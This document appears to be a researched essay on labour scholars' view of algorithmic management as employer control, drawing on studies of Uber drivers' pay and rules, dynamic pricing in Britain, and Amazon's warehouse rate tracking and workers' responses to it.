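# Labor scholars on algorithmic management as employer power

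## Algorithmic management and the theory of workplace control

Algorithmic management is the use of software to wholly or partly take over managers' work of assigning, monitoring and evaluating tasks, setting pay and disciplining workers. A shop that uses a program to set its weekly rota practices it, and so does a delivery company whose couriers never meet a supervisor. Most scholars who write about algorithmic management study how it affects the relation between a firm and its workers. A large group of them hold the employer-power view, which is that firms use it to control workers, so the conflict is between employers and workers.

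The term "algorithmic management" comes from Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, who applied it to "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and to the institutional arrangements that support those algorithms in practice. They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers, checked the drivers' accounts against interviews with 12 passengers, and read drivers' forums and the companies' own publications. Their definition doesn't require AI. For example, the two companies judged drivers partly by acceptance rate, which is the number of rides accepted divided by the number of requests sent. Mateescu and Nguyen (2019), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, also include tools that only partly automate a decision. *Algorithmic Management*, a 2024 review essay in the *Weizenbaum Journal*, cites a representative survey of Spain and Germany in which scheduling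 was the most common use. Scheduling software tends to depend on a human manager's input.

### The problem of buying time

A firm that hires someone for eight hours doesn't know how much work they will do in that time. Labor process theory studies how employers turn the working time they buy into work done, and how workers resist. Its modern starting point is Harry Braverman's Marxist book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman wrote that the worker sells "the power to labor over an agreed period of time". Smith's *Rediscovery of the Labour Process* explains that the contract usually fixes the wage in advance and leaves the work itself to the employer's discretion. The employer therefore has to find some means of control, but control is never complete because the capacity to work can't be separated from a person with a will of their own.

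Braverman thought employers solved the problem of control by taking knowledge away from workers. Managers study how a craft worker does the job, keep what they learn to themselves, and hand the job back in small steps that almost anyone can do for less pay. In *Labour Process Theory*, Bagnardi and Maccarrone (2023) set out the later objections that Braverman assumed deskilling was general and neglected workers' resistance and the role of the state. These omissions matter for software too, because a reader relying only on Braverman would expect each new system to control workers as intended.

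In *Contested Terrain* (1979), the radical economist Richard Edwards supplied much of what was missing. He treated workplace control as a continuing struggle in which employers devise a system, workers find its weak points, and employers devise a new one. In small firms the boss watches people directly, which Edwards called simple control. Technical control builds supervision into the machinery. On an assembly line, the belt sets the order and pace of the work, output is easy to count, and job seekers outside are a standing threat to workers who will not cooperate. But the line also brings many workers together in one place and gives them the power to disrupt production. Bureaucratic control relies on written rules and job ladders. A job description defines the task, a supervisor judges the worker's performance, and promotion or dismissal follows company policy.

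Edwards argued that employers have to direct, evaluate and discipline workers under any system of control. Later writers have found this argument more durable than his historical account. Smith notes that scholars now see forms of control as coexisting, whereas Edwards saw them as evolving in cycles.

### Six mechanisms

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, ask how this scheme changes when employers exercise control through software. Their article reviews research from many fields and reports no new fieldwork. Katherine Kellogg studies work and organizations at a business school, Melissa Valentine is in management science and engineering, and Angèle Christin is in communication, so "labor sociologists" describes them only loosely. Lee and colleagues, who coined the term "algorithmic management," came from human-computer interaction. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin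 were countering a management and economics literature that had mostly counted efficiency gains. They say openly that labor process theory led them to bring out the harms, so their article is not a balanced assessment.

They argue that software differs from the assembly line and the rulebook in four ways. It is comprehensive, because sensors, cameras and text analysis pick up behavior that no foreman could count, even the mood of a team's chat. It is instantaneous, so a penalty or reward can follow at once, whereas piece rates on a factory floor used to change every couple of months. It is interactive, because people outside the firm also supply information, as when hotel managers judge their staff by guests' TripAdvisor reviews. It is also often opaque.

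They give three causes for the opacity, which they take from the information scholar Jenna Burrell. Firms keep their data and formulas secret. Most workers lack the technical training to understand them. With machine learning, in which a program infers its own rules from data, even specialists may be unable to work out why it produced a particular result. Only the third cause depends on AI. Firms can also keep simple formulas secret, so even simple software can give workers scores they can't explain.

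Kellogg and colleagues later add that algorithmic management also differs from bureaucratic control in removing managers. Bureaucracies were rigid, but a worker could plead a special case to someone with some discretion.

The authors assign two mechanisms to each of Edwards's three tasks and call the set the six Rs. Employers direct workers by recommending and restricting, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

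Recommending means offering suggestions that steer workers toward the choice the employer prefers. At a telecommunications company, salespeople received recommendations from a machine-learning model but could not see the basis for them. The salespeople were paid on commission, and the model often disagreed with their judgment of which customers were worth pursuing. They complied only symbolically, and the company eventually fired many of them. The review does not report whose choices sold more, so readers cannot tell whether the tool was bad or whether it was good and the staff disliked it. Another of the review's examples of recommending fits the theory less well, because it is hard to see a struggle over effort in it. Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that connects people in crisis with volunteer counselors, found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict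 a need for emergency aid. It moved messages with that word up the queue, and the wait for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

Restricting means limiting what information workers can see or what they can do. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, monitored the chat between freelancers and clients for words such as "Skype", "phone" and "email". When one appeared, an automatic message reminded the freelancer of the agreement not to work with clients outside the platform.

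Recording is the collection of fine-grained data on what workers do, often in real time. The parcel company UPS estimated that saving one keystroke per driver per day was worth $100,000 a year, and saving one minute was worth almost $15 million. Savings of this size give a firm reason to measure a driver's day so closely. Recording also bears directly on Braverman's problem, since the company gains the extra minute while the wage bill stays the same.

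Rating combines such records with other people's opinions to produce a score. One company gave each of its contractors a single "kharma" number, which combined ratings from managers, peers and clients with the contractor's record on budgets and deadlines. Contractors with higher numbers got better access to further projects. People were still involved in the scoring. One product manager, for example, promised to push the button on the team's scores as soon as they finished a milestone.

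"Replacing" here means that the firm quickly, sometimes automatically, removes a worker who falls short and brings in another worker, not a machine. Upwork, for example, closed the accounts of freelancers who kept submitting proposals without winning any work. Suspending or removing a worker's account on a platform is called deactivation. The threat of replacement is old, but the pool of potential replacements is now global, and at the time of the review many labor platforms had three contractors for every client.

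Rewarding gives high performers more work, money or recognition, often immediately. One employer ran a basketball game for its sales staff in which warm leads counted as layups and cold calls as jump shots, with animations on large screens around the office. Factory workers had long made up games to get through the day, and the sociologist Michael Burawoy argued in 1979 that playing them led workers to accept the rules of the workplace. Management, however, made up the basketball game. Researchers found that some sales staff refused to learn its rules, called the games unfair and did not play.

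Kellogg and colleagues also argue that employers deliberately create information asymmetries, withholding what workers need to know to decide well. In their view, employers do this to limit workers' choices and keep them from contesting how the firm divides the gains. A firm that presents its system as fully automatic also leaves workers without anyone to blame. Deliberate secrecy is well documented. One marketplace for skilled freelancers replaced an open star rating with a hidden score, and users could no longer tell which criteria determined their ratings. The motive is less certain. Kellogg and colleagues also report that platforms hide their formulas to discourage manipulation and inflated ratings, and an honest firm might do so for the same reasons.

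### Algoactivism

Edwards expected workers to resist every system of control, and Kellogg and colleagues coin the word "algoactivism" for their resistance to algorithmic control. They find four forms of it. The first is individual and practical. Fashion buyers adapted automated recommendations to fit their own experience, and freelancers made clients guarantee a high rating before the contract began, or offered to work for free when they risked a bad one. The second, platform organizing, is collective. Workers trade advice in online forums, warn each other about bad clients, or join cooperatives that own the platform. One consortium of such cooperatives listed 281 organizations. The third, discursive framing, is public argument over whether algorithms are fair, accountable and transparent. The fourth is legal mobilization, through unions, courts and legislatures. The union at UPS won an agreement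 that the company must write tracking into drivers' contracts, may not track drivers without telling them, and may not discipline them on the data alone.

These achievements are very unequal. The UPS agreement limits what the company may do with its recordings. When a freelancer works unpaid to rescue a rating, that is closer to submission than to activism. The main example of discursive framing is the news organization ProPublica's 2016 analysis of a risk score for criminal defendants, and the dispute that followed among journalists, academics and the company that sold the score. That example involves no employer. Some systems also leave workers little room for such tactics. The review mentions warehouse workers with handheld scanners, who found gaming the system extremely difficult.

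### What the framework leaves open

Kellogg and colleagues make their most important concession about bias. Critics had shown that a model trained on past decisions can repeat the discrimination in them. But the literature lacked counterfactuals, Kellogg and colleagues write, so it was not clear if and when the new processes were worse or better than the old ones. A biased program may have replaced a more biased supervisor. The same gap affects much of the rest of the review, because most of the studies describe people under a software system without comparing them with similar people under a human manager.

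Where the review cites comparisons, some favor the software. One study of workplace disputes found that employers who relied on personal relationships could follow due process less closely than those who used algorithmic systems. On freelance platforms, clients at first discriminated against workers from lower-income countries, but data on individual workers' quality eventually helped those workers overcome it. Three platforms that offered similar small tasks controlled workers quite differently, and one let them choose their hours more freely. The authors conclude that neither the technology nor the type of work dictates how employers use these systems. This is broadly consistent with the employer-power view, since it leaves the choice with employers, but it counts against any suggestion that the six mechanisms harm workers wherever they appear.

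The evidence is also narrower than the long bibliography suggests. The review cites the same study of Uber drivers, by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, under all six mechanisms. Uber had no established relations between managers and staff for the software to disturb, and Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic management in a work context*, doubt that findings from such companies apply directly to ordinary ones. In an ordinary firm, they argue, software takes over only a few managerial functions, partly because it is expensive and the returns are uncertain. It spreads fastest where it adds to managers' power. Their example is automated scheduling in retail, which lets stores assign fragmented shifts at short notice and leaves workers with the stress and unstable income.

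Jarrahi and colleagues argue that software can strengthen management as a whole while weakening the individual manager, a distinction missing from the six Rs. Recruiters who used AI hiring tools found new pools of candidates, but they had too little control over the criteria behind the recommendations and sometimes lost the chance to develop their own strategies. Ordinary firms also tend to rent their systems from outside suppliers, which can leave their managers unable to adjust the software or understand how it works. Those managers can hardly use the software's opacity against their staff, although senior management may still benefit from it.

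*Algorithmic Management* (2024) argues more generally that researchers have focused too much on what the software can do and too little on the politics of how people use it. The essay credits the 2020 review with a helpful framework and with showing that the practice extends beyond platforms, but notes that research outside platforms remained largely confined to warehouses. It also uses a scale of automation from earlier work by the sociologist Alex Wood. In a "conditional" system, human managers step in when the software prompts them; in a "high" one, the software runs without needing them; and in a "full" one, they cannot intervene. Most known cases are conditional. Even in warehouses, managers encourage and discipline workers when the system prompts them to, so the removal of managers that Kellogg and colleagues describe is still the exception.

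The studies that the essay recommends look at bargaining. In several German firms, works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, have had real influence on how management uses these systems, though they achieve little where few workers belong to a union. Research on wearable devices gives perhaps the clearest result. In labor-intensive workplaces where workers had little bargaining power, the devices standardized tasks, left workers fewer decisions and led to staff cuts. Where workers had strong bargaining power, the same standardization made the work less intense. This finding supports Edwards better than a catalog of mechanisms can, because the outcome varied with the strength of the two sides. However, it covers only the short term, and the researchers warn that work could intensify later in capital-intensive plants, where employers want the devices mainly to make labor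 more flexible.

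## How Uber directs its drivers

Kellogg and colleagues relied heavily on *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), a study of Uber drivers by Alex Rosenblat, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, and Luke Stark of New York University. The study ran from December 2014 to September 2015. Rosenblat and Stark drew on five online forums where drivers compared experiences, collected about 1,350 items, including posts and e-mails from Uber's support staff, and interviewed seven drivers at length. They also examined the app's design and the company's contracts and advertising.

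They warn that these drivers may not represent Uber drivers in general, because people who seek out a forum may hold stronger opinions or have run into trouble. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many drivers felt badly treated or what a typical driver earned, but much better evidence of Uber's rules, which could affect anyone who used the app.

### What drivers could see and refuse

In 2015 a driver who received a request had about 15 seconds to accept it, without seeing the destination or the fare. Jason, a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, said he might drive 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. Uber required a high acceptance rate, such as 80% or 90%, and a low cancellation rate, such as 5% in San Francisco. Drivers who canceled unprofitable trips risked deactivation. *Uber's 'Partner-Bosses'* (Rosenblat 2016) reports that those who declined too many requests could be locked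 out of the app for 10 or 30 minutes.

In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare on UberX, the company's most common service, was $5 in September 2015. Uber took a $1 "safe rides fee" and then a commission of at least 20% on the remaining $4. At a 20% commission, Uber kept $1.80, or 36% of the fare, and the driver received $3.20, out of which they had to pay for fuel and other expenses. The flat fee took the largest share of the fare on the shortest trips, which drivers could not identify in advance.

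Uber had a good reason for hiding destinations. Drivers who know where a passenger is going can refuse to serve certain neighborhoods, and Rosenblat and Stark accept that the rule can prevent this kind of discrimination. But Uber could have hidden the destination and still compensated drivers for driving a long way to pick up passengers for short rides. It left much of that cost with the drivers, and the employer-power view explains this choice better than the discrimination argument does.

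Surge pricing raised fares where requests exceeded the supply of drivers. The app marked these areas in color on a map, and drivers headed for them. However, the surge rate depended on the passenger's location, not the driver's. Someone who drove into a zone marked at 3.5 times the normal fare could receive a request from an adjacent area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the surge disappeared. Forum members told newcomers, "Don't chase the surge." Uber also discouraged drivers from holding out for higher fares. In 2014 a support worker told one driver that a passenger had complained that he or she canceled a trip to wait for a surge, and that more complaints could lead to deactivation.

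Hourly guarantees made driving more like an ordinary shift. Uber promised selected drivers a minimum hourly income, such as $22 or $40, which applied only if their fares came to less. To qualify, drivers typically had to accept 90% of requests, complete at least one trip an hour, stay online for 50 minutes of every hour and keep a high rating. Some guarantees also required trips to start in a particular area, such as central Los Angeles. Uber did not disclose how it chose the drivers. Drivers could decline the offer, but Rosenblat and Stark argue that low base rates steered them toward these stricter terms.

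The app also urged drivers to keep working. When one driver was logging off, Uber asked if they were sure, mentioned very high demand nearby and ended the message with "Make more money, don't stop now!" Uber sent other messages forecasting busy nights. When one driver complained that the supposed biggest night of the year was dead, support replied that Uber based its forecasts on previous years and that they would never be completely accurate.

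Passengers did much of the supervising. They rated drivers from one to five stars, and a driver needed an average of around 4.6, depending on the city, to stay on the app. The average covered the last 500 rated trips, but some drivers received deactivation notices after low ratings on their last 25 or 50. A driver who got four stars every time would fall below the cutoff, and some put up signs in their cars to explain this to passengers. Many drivers offered passengers bottled water or phone chargers. Uber sent emails describing how highly rated drivers behaved and, when drivers sued, told the court that these were only suggestions.

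Some drivers liked the monitoring. Sarah, in Seattle, approved of the route log because it stopped drivers from taking passengers the long way round. But when a drunk passenger complained about an inefficient route, Uber cut the pay of Larry, a driver near Austin, roughly in half for the trip. He got the money back by sending in dashboard-camera footage of the passenger giving him turn-by-turn directions.

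### A manager described as a market

Rosenblat and Stark also argue that Uber's talk of algorithms and markets hides its role as a manager. In 2013 Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, defended surge prices by saying, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." He added that the company had algorithms to determine what the market was. By that reasoning, low pay results from supply and demand, and no one at Uber is responsible for it.

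Uber still set many of the terms of drivers' work. It set the base rates per mile and per minute in each city, and its contract allowed drivers to negotiate a lower fare but not a higher one. In January 2016 it cut rates in 100 North American cities. Uber typically told drivers that lower fares would bring in enough extra trips to raise their hourly earnings, a claim that drivers in the forums called "Uber math". It also chose not to pay drivers for returning a passenger's lost phone. In its messages, Uber often described forecasts of demand in the same words as live measurements, so drivers could easily confuse the two.

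Kalanick's statement is partly true, since surge prices responded to demand and Uber could not ignore what passengers were willing to pay. But Uber wrote the formula, chose the base rate that the surge multiplied, and decided how much of the result drivers and passengers could see. Responding to a market does not rule out managing workers, since ordinary employers do both.

### Drivers as customers

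Seven interviews are a thin basis for claims about a company of Uber's size. Rosenblat's *Uberland* (2018) draws on much broader fieldwork, which its publisher, University of California Press, describes as covering more than 25 cities in the United States and Canada over four years. The book also devotes more space to what drivers gained. One driver, Freddy, managed a fast-food restaurant full time and spent his vacation driving in Atlanta, three hours from home. He slept in his front passenger seat, sometimes worked 14 to 16 hours in a day and aimed to make $200. He also loved meeting people and was proud to be earning "double money", since he was still receiving vacation pay.

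The book's main addition to the theory concerns what Uber called its workers, first entrepreneurs and then customers. At a January 2015 hearing on whether drivers were employees, Uber's lawyer said that the company licensed software to them for a fee. Rosenblat points out that if this were right, Uber would have no labor problems, however many drivers sued or protested. Edward Chen, the federal judge in the case, rejected the reasoning: "Uber does not sell software; it sells rides."

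Law professor Ryan Calo and Rosenblat (2017) propose in *The Taking Economy* that if drivers are consumers, as Uber describes them, consumer protection law should protect them. That law has long dealt with sellers who know more than their customers do. Calo and Rosenblat object more to Uber being the only party that holds the data than to how much it holds.

The scholars' best example is the cancellation fee. Uber owed a driver $5 or $10 if the driver waited five minutes and the passenger didn't appear, but its app had no timer. When one driver asked for time stamps, support replied that the wait had lasted 4 minutes and 59 seconds. Guaranteed pay led to similar disputes. Support could tell a driver who believed she had accepted every request that her acceptance rate was 78%, too low for the guarantee, and she had no way to check.

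Calo and Rosenblat cannot tell whether Uber designed the system to underpay drivers or slow phones and network delays were to blame. This uncertainty supports their complaint about information but weakens any accusation of deliberate cheating. Lyft, Uber's main competitor, already displayed a timer. Uber commented on a draft of the essay and denied intending to harm drivers. By June 2017, it was adding a timer in some cities.

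Uber relaxed some of its 2015 rules over the next two years. In August 2016 it replaced permanent deactivation for low acceptance rates with temporary suspensions. In May 2017 it told Calo and Rosenblat that it had phased out hourly guarantees and that promotions in many large cities no longer depended on acceptance rates. That July, however, Rosenblat found a promotion in San Francisco that required drivers to accept 75% of requests. Uber had also reduced the information it gave drivers in October 2015, when it removed the exact surge rates from their map and left only the colors.

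### What flexible hours are worth

In a 2015 survey that Uber commissioned, 85% of drivers agreed that flexibility was a major reason they chose to drive for the company. Hall and Krueger (2018) found in *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners* that most drivers had a job before they joined and that many kept it. Drivers also often said they wanted to smooth out fluctuations in their income. Uber funded Krueger's research, as Rosenblat noted in 2016, but the findings fit drivers like Freddy. The company's data also showed that only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later.

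Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, estimated what this flexibility was worth, using hourly records for nearly 200,000 UberX drivers in the United States from September 2015 to April 2016. Their method relies on the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which someone would work in a given hour. If a driver works when the expected pay is $15 an hour but stays home when it is $25, then, other things being equal, the driver must value the free time more in the second case. From many such choices, they estimated how each driver's reservation wage varied over the week and how much it shifted unpredictably, as when a child falls ill. The unpredictable hourly shifts were large, with a median standard deviation of about $13.

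A driver's surplus for an hour of work is the pay minus the lowest wage the driver would accept for that hour. Chen and colleagues added up this surplus under Uber's system and under hypothetical alternatives, such as taxi shifts or a schedule fixed for a month. Drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's system as from less flexible ones. If they had to work inflexible hours at the same pay, they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds.

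This is strong evidence that drivers benefit from choosing their own hours, but it is a limited reply to Rosenblat and Stark. Chen and colleagues compare Uber with more rigid schedules, not with an equally flexible service that shows destinations or pays for waiting. Their base calculation also assumes that drivers know what each hour will pay, and drivers in the forums complained that they didn't know this. However, the economists also test other assumptions about drivers' expectations.

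Chen and colleagues acknowledge that drivers who chose Uber probably value flexibility more than other workers. They cite an experiment by Mas and Pallais in which applicants for call-center jobs were, on average, willing to give up little pay for flexibility. They also disclose that one author worked for Uber and another, a former employee, held stock options. Uber could review the paper only to check that it did not present confidential information misleadingly, and could not dispute its findings.

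They also argue that letting people work whenever they want makes pay low and uncertain. Because Uber doesn't cap the number of drivers at work, pay in any hour depends on what the last driver to log on will accept. Labor scholars describe much the same mechanism more harshly, as an oversupply of workers who wait at their own expense.

### After the fixed commission

Drivers in Britain could once work out how much Uber kept. The fare depended on distance and time, and the company took 20% of it, later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. Software now sets the fare and the driver's payment for each trip, based on location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. The take rate, the share of the fare that the platform keeps, therefore varies from trip to trip.

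Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the effects in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, using records from Uber's systems. People in Britain have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, used this right on behalf of 258 drivers, and the University of Oxford researchers analyzed more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

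They measured hourly pay in two ways, because drivers and Uber disagree about what counts as work. An employment tribunal had ruled that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real pay per hour, tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 |
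| Real pay per hour, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's income after driver pay, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it, and they leave out drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Real pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition, which counts waiting time, but by only 3% on Uber's. The ratio of the two pay figures suggests that paid work filled about 60% of drivers' available time before the change and 53% after it, so most of the loss came from longer gaps between trips. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

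Uber's mean take rate didn't change, but its income per hour rose by 38% because it took a larger share of the more expensive trips. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, for example, its mean take rate is 25%, but it collects £17 of the £50, whereas a flat 25% would give it £12.50. On some real trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The 38% figure needs some caution because the earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic, and a change in Uber's records left no usable take rates for the following year.

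Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Those who earned more accepted somewhat more of the trips offered to them, and their share of the fare clustered more closely around 76%. Binns and colleagues think these two small differences together may explain at least part of the gap between the groups. The groups did not differ clearly in experience or hours worked.

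The researchers also tested whether past experience still helped predict what a trip would pay. They fitted a statistical model to one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and applied it to another year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 means the model did worse than guessing the average. A model built on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one built on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful.

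Their other results make this conclusion less secure. A model built on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had wiped out the older patterns. Something unusual in the 2022 data may have contributed to the collapse. A model built on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on trips from 2024, so pay soon followed a regular pattern again. Drivers could in principle learn this pattern, although each has far less data than the researchers did.

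Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. Their 258 drivers are a small part of a British workforce of about 100,000, and people who sign up with Worker Info Exchange may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. The organization helped choose the research questions and uses the results in its campaigns. James Farrar, the former driver who runs it, had already campaigned successfully for drivers' status as workers. These ties are a reason to examine the choice of measures closely, but they cast less doubt on the payment records, which came from Uber.

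In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did not recognize the figures and that some claims were "totally false". It also said that its average share had been stable for several years, which is consistent with the study's finding that the mean take rate stayed at 25%. The BBC reported a rise from 25% to 29% without explaining that these figures were medians.

### Pay and trip information in 2026

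Uber says it now shows British drivers what they will earn from a trip before they accept it, which the typical American driver could not see in 2015. Since December 2024 it has also shown them its average take rate each week, though this figure is not directly comparable with the study's because Uber subtracts passenger discounts and some outside charges from its share. Drivers still cannot see what the passenger paid for a particular trip, and Uber forbids them to ask. They also cannot see how Uber calculated their pay, whereas the typical driver in 2015 knew the formula.

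Drivers apparently have less time than before to decide whether to accept a trip. *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026), a report by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, presents accounts from 11 platform workers, with material from Worker Info Exchange and academics at Nottingham Trent University. One of the workers, Mehmet, has driven for Uber in London for almost nine years and describes a six-second countdown. He recalls a passenger who paid £25 for a trip that earned him £12.50. He also believes that the software caps his income. His account is good evidence of what the work is like, but he cannot confirm that a cap exists.

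The TUC also suggests that Uber personalizes pay, so that two drivers could receive different offers for the same job. The Oxford study found that drivers' earnings diverged, but it did not test whether Uber pays two drivers differently for the same trip. Other evidence that Uber tailors its offers comes from a 2024 call with investors, in which its chief executive spoke of targeting trips according to drivers' behavior and "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

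The TUC wants the government to end dynamic pay by 2029 and return to pay based on time and distance, with a consistent commission. It argues that more disclosure would do little, because drivers already know about dynamic pricing and can't afford to refuse the work. It also argues that a union cannot negotiate over a pay rate that does not exist. The GMB union does have an agreement with Uber, and Worker Info Exchange has begun collective legal action over the pay system. Colorado has relied on a disclosure law, which requires platforms to tell drivers a trip's fare, distance and direction before they accept it.

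A fixed commission would make Uber's share visible again and stop it from taking a larger percentage of expensive trips. It would not directly shorten the wait between trips, where most of the measured loss in hourly pay arose. The TUC's separate demand that platforms pay drivers for waiting time addresses that loss more directly. Paying for waiting time would also give Uber a reason to limit how many drivers can log on at once, which could reduce the flexibility that Chen and colleagues found so valuable to drivers.

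## How Amazon sets and tracks the pace of warehouse work

Amazon uses barcode scanners for much of the supervision in its warehouses, as Uber used passengers to supervise its drivers. Workers scan nearly everything they handle, and the company's software uses the scans to continuously track how fast each person works. This is technical control in Edwards's sense, except that scanners time each worker separately, while an assembly line sets one pace for everyone.

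Critics claim that Amazon tracks its workers' speed, that the tracking makes them work faster, and that the faster pace injures them. Amazon's own documents prove the tracking and give fairly strong evidence that it raises the pace. The link to injuries is harder to prove, and Amazon disputes it.

### From a scan to a warning

At the start of a shift, workers scan the barcode on their badge, which identifies them and their job. Pickers, who collect items for customers' orders, then repeatedly scan a container, a shelf location and the item. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes this routine from interviews with 16 workers at 16 fulfillment centers, the large warehouses where Amazon stores goods and packs orders. Cheon also followed three online forums for workers between 2020 and 2022, but did not have access to the warehouses.

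The software calculates a "rate", the number of items processed per hour, and a "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans. Someone who scans 300 items in an hour has a takt time of 12 seconds. The software also measures inactivity. Amazon said in 2024 that "unknown idle time" builds up when a worker is logged on but inactive, or has been logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. More than an hour of it in a shift counts as "time off task". In 2020, a five-minute gap between scans counted as time off task.

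These definitions appear in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report from the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). Staff working for its chairman, Bernie Sanders, interviewed 135 people and obtained more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, but only 285 documents from Amazon. The staff were not neutral, as Sanders's letter opening the inquiry, reprinted in the committee's *Appendix C*, already called conditions in the warehouses "dangerous and illegal". But the report's account of how the tracking works relies heavily on Amazon's internal files and letters from its lawyers.

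Pickers told the committee of targets as high as 450 items an hour, or one every eight seconds. Workers who sealed small packages by machine had a target of 600 an hour, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. Amazon said in 2023 that it did not require employees to meet "specific productivity speeds or targets". That is hard to reconcile with a photograph of a warehouse whiteboard listing hourly rates, or with an internal audit form on which a worker was supposed to name the target rate (250) and takt time (12 seconds). Amazon's 2024 claim that it has no "fixed quotas" is easier to defend, because the targets vary by building, job and season, and Amazon uses a ranking to decide whom to discipline for slow work.

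Each week the software compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building and identifies the slowest 5% for possible discipline. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, although Amazon says this happens very rarely. New workers are exempt for their first 160 hours. In 2020 the system also exempted anyone working at more than half the target rate, but the Senate HELP Committee could not establish whether it still did. Without this second exemption, which protects most slow workers, the slowest 5% would face possible discipline however fast everyone worked.

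Software does the recording, calculating and ranking, and the committee describes the speed warnings as automatic too. But managers make decisions about idle time. In December 2023 the system logged 48 minutes of idle time for a worker who said they had needed the restroom several times. A manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, and gave the worker a written warning for the other 34.

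Cheon and Erickson found the same discretion from the workers' side. Scanners log people out without warning and conveyor belts break down. A worker then has to persuade a manager that the gap in their record was not their fault. Some jobs, such as restocking packing stations, produce no scans at all, so someone has to enter the hours by hand. Several workers said a good relationship with their manager protected their record. Alex Wood calls this "conditional" automation.

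Managers, however, also have limited freedom. At several warehouses, junior managers must audit the slowest workers every shift. On one audit form, the manager records whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen. Two of these managers told the committee that their own bosses held them accountable for the audits.

### Whether tracking raises the pace

The most direct evidence that tracking affects the pace of work comes from early March 2020, when Amazon suspended its tracking of individual rates as the pandemic began. About two weeks later, it also stopped issuing speed warnings. Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study of warehouse injuries, found that idle time then rose. Its researchers thought workers were breaking up long stretches of fast work. Handwashing and social distancing would also have lengthened the gaps between scans, so some of the increase may not reflect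 workers choosing a slower pace. But Amazon's leaders evidently believed the pressure worked. They refused to make the suspension permanent because they were concerned about productivity and on-time delivery, according to Soteria's records.

Amazon also encourages speed with computer games at workstations, in which players advance by working faster. According to an internal auditing system, workers who use the games become 20% more productive over time. Keen workers may be more likely to play, so the games may cause only part of this increase.

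For *Pain Points* (2023), Gutelius and Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 current workers at 451 Amazon facilities in 42 states. Some 77% said Amazon's technology could tell, always or most of the time, if they weren't actively working, compared with 47% in a separate survey of American warehouse workers. Amazon ranked their pace against other people's always or most of the time, according to 58%, compared with 46% in the industry. And 41% felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time.

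Amazon did not provide a list of employees, so the researchers advertised on Facebook to people who named Amazon as their employer or lived near its warehouses. They weighted the answers to match the race and gender of Amazon's workforce, but this wouldn't correct for unhappy workers being more likely to respond. The funders included the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, and Oxfam America. Still, 64% of respondents said worker safety was a high priority at Amazon, and 61% said they could meet their targets without risking their health. Some 45% said the monitoring was mainly for control or discipline, while 36% said it was mainly for developing workers' skills.

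### Tricks and consent

The people Cheon and Erickson interviewed had many "tricks" for improving their numbers. A worker shelving ten copies of a book can scan one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten away together. Pickers given a spread-out route log off for five minutes so that the system will pass it to someone else, and hope to get a better one. One worker printed out the barcodes for items and locations so that she could scan them without walking between shelves. Others have a nearby coworker scan an item for them while they are in the restroom. These tricks can raise the recorded rate without anyone moving faster, so Amazon's figures are a less exact measure of effort than they appear to be.

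Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks through Burawoy's argument about factory games in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). Burawoy took a job in a factory where workers earned a bonus for beating the quota, and he found that they treated this as a game they called "making out". They improvised tools and sped up their machines to win. He became absorbed in the game himself, and didn't think the extra money explained why. He reasoned that people can't play a game while questioning its rules, so the players ended up cooperating in producing more for the factory's owners, and management had little need for coercion.

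At Amazon, most of the tricks workers use deceive the company's software but still serve its aim of a high work rate. Cheon and Erickson call this "active consenting-resistance". They distinguish it from breaking rules unnoticed, such as resting on a case of water, and from refusing to take part at all, such as using a fake GPS location to clock in.

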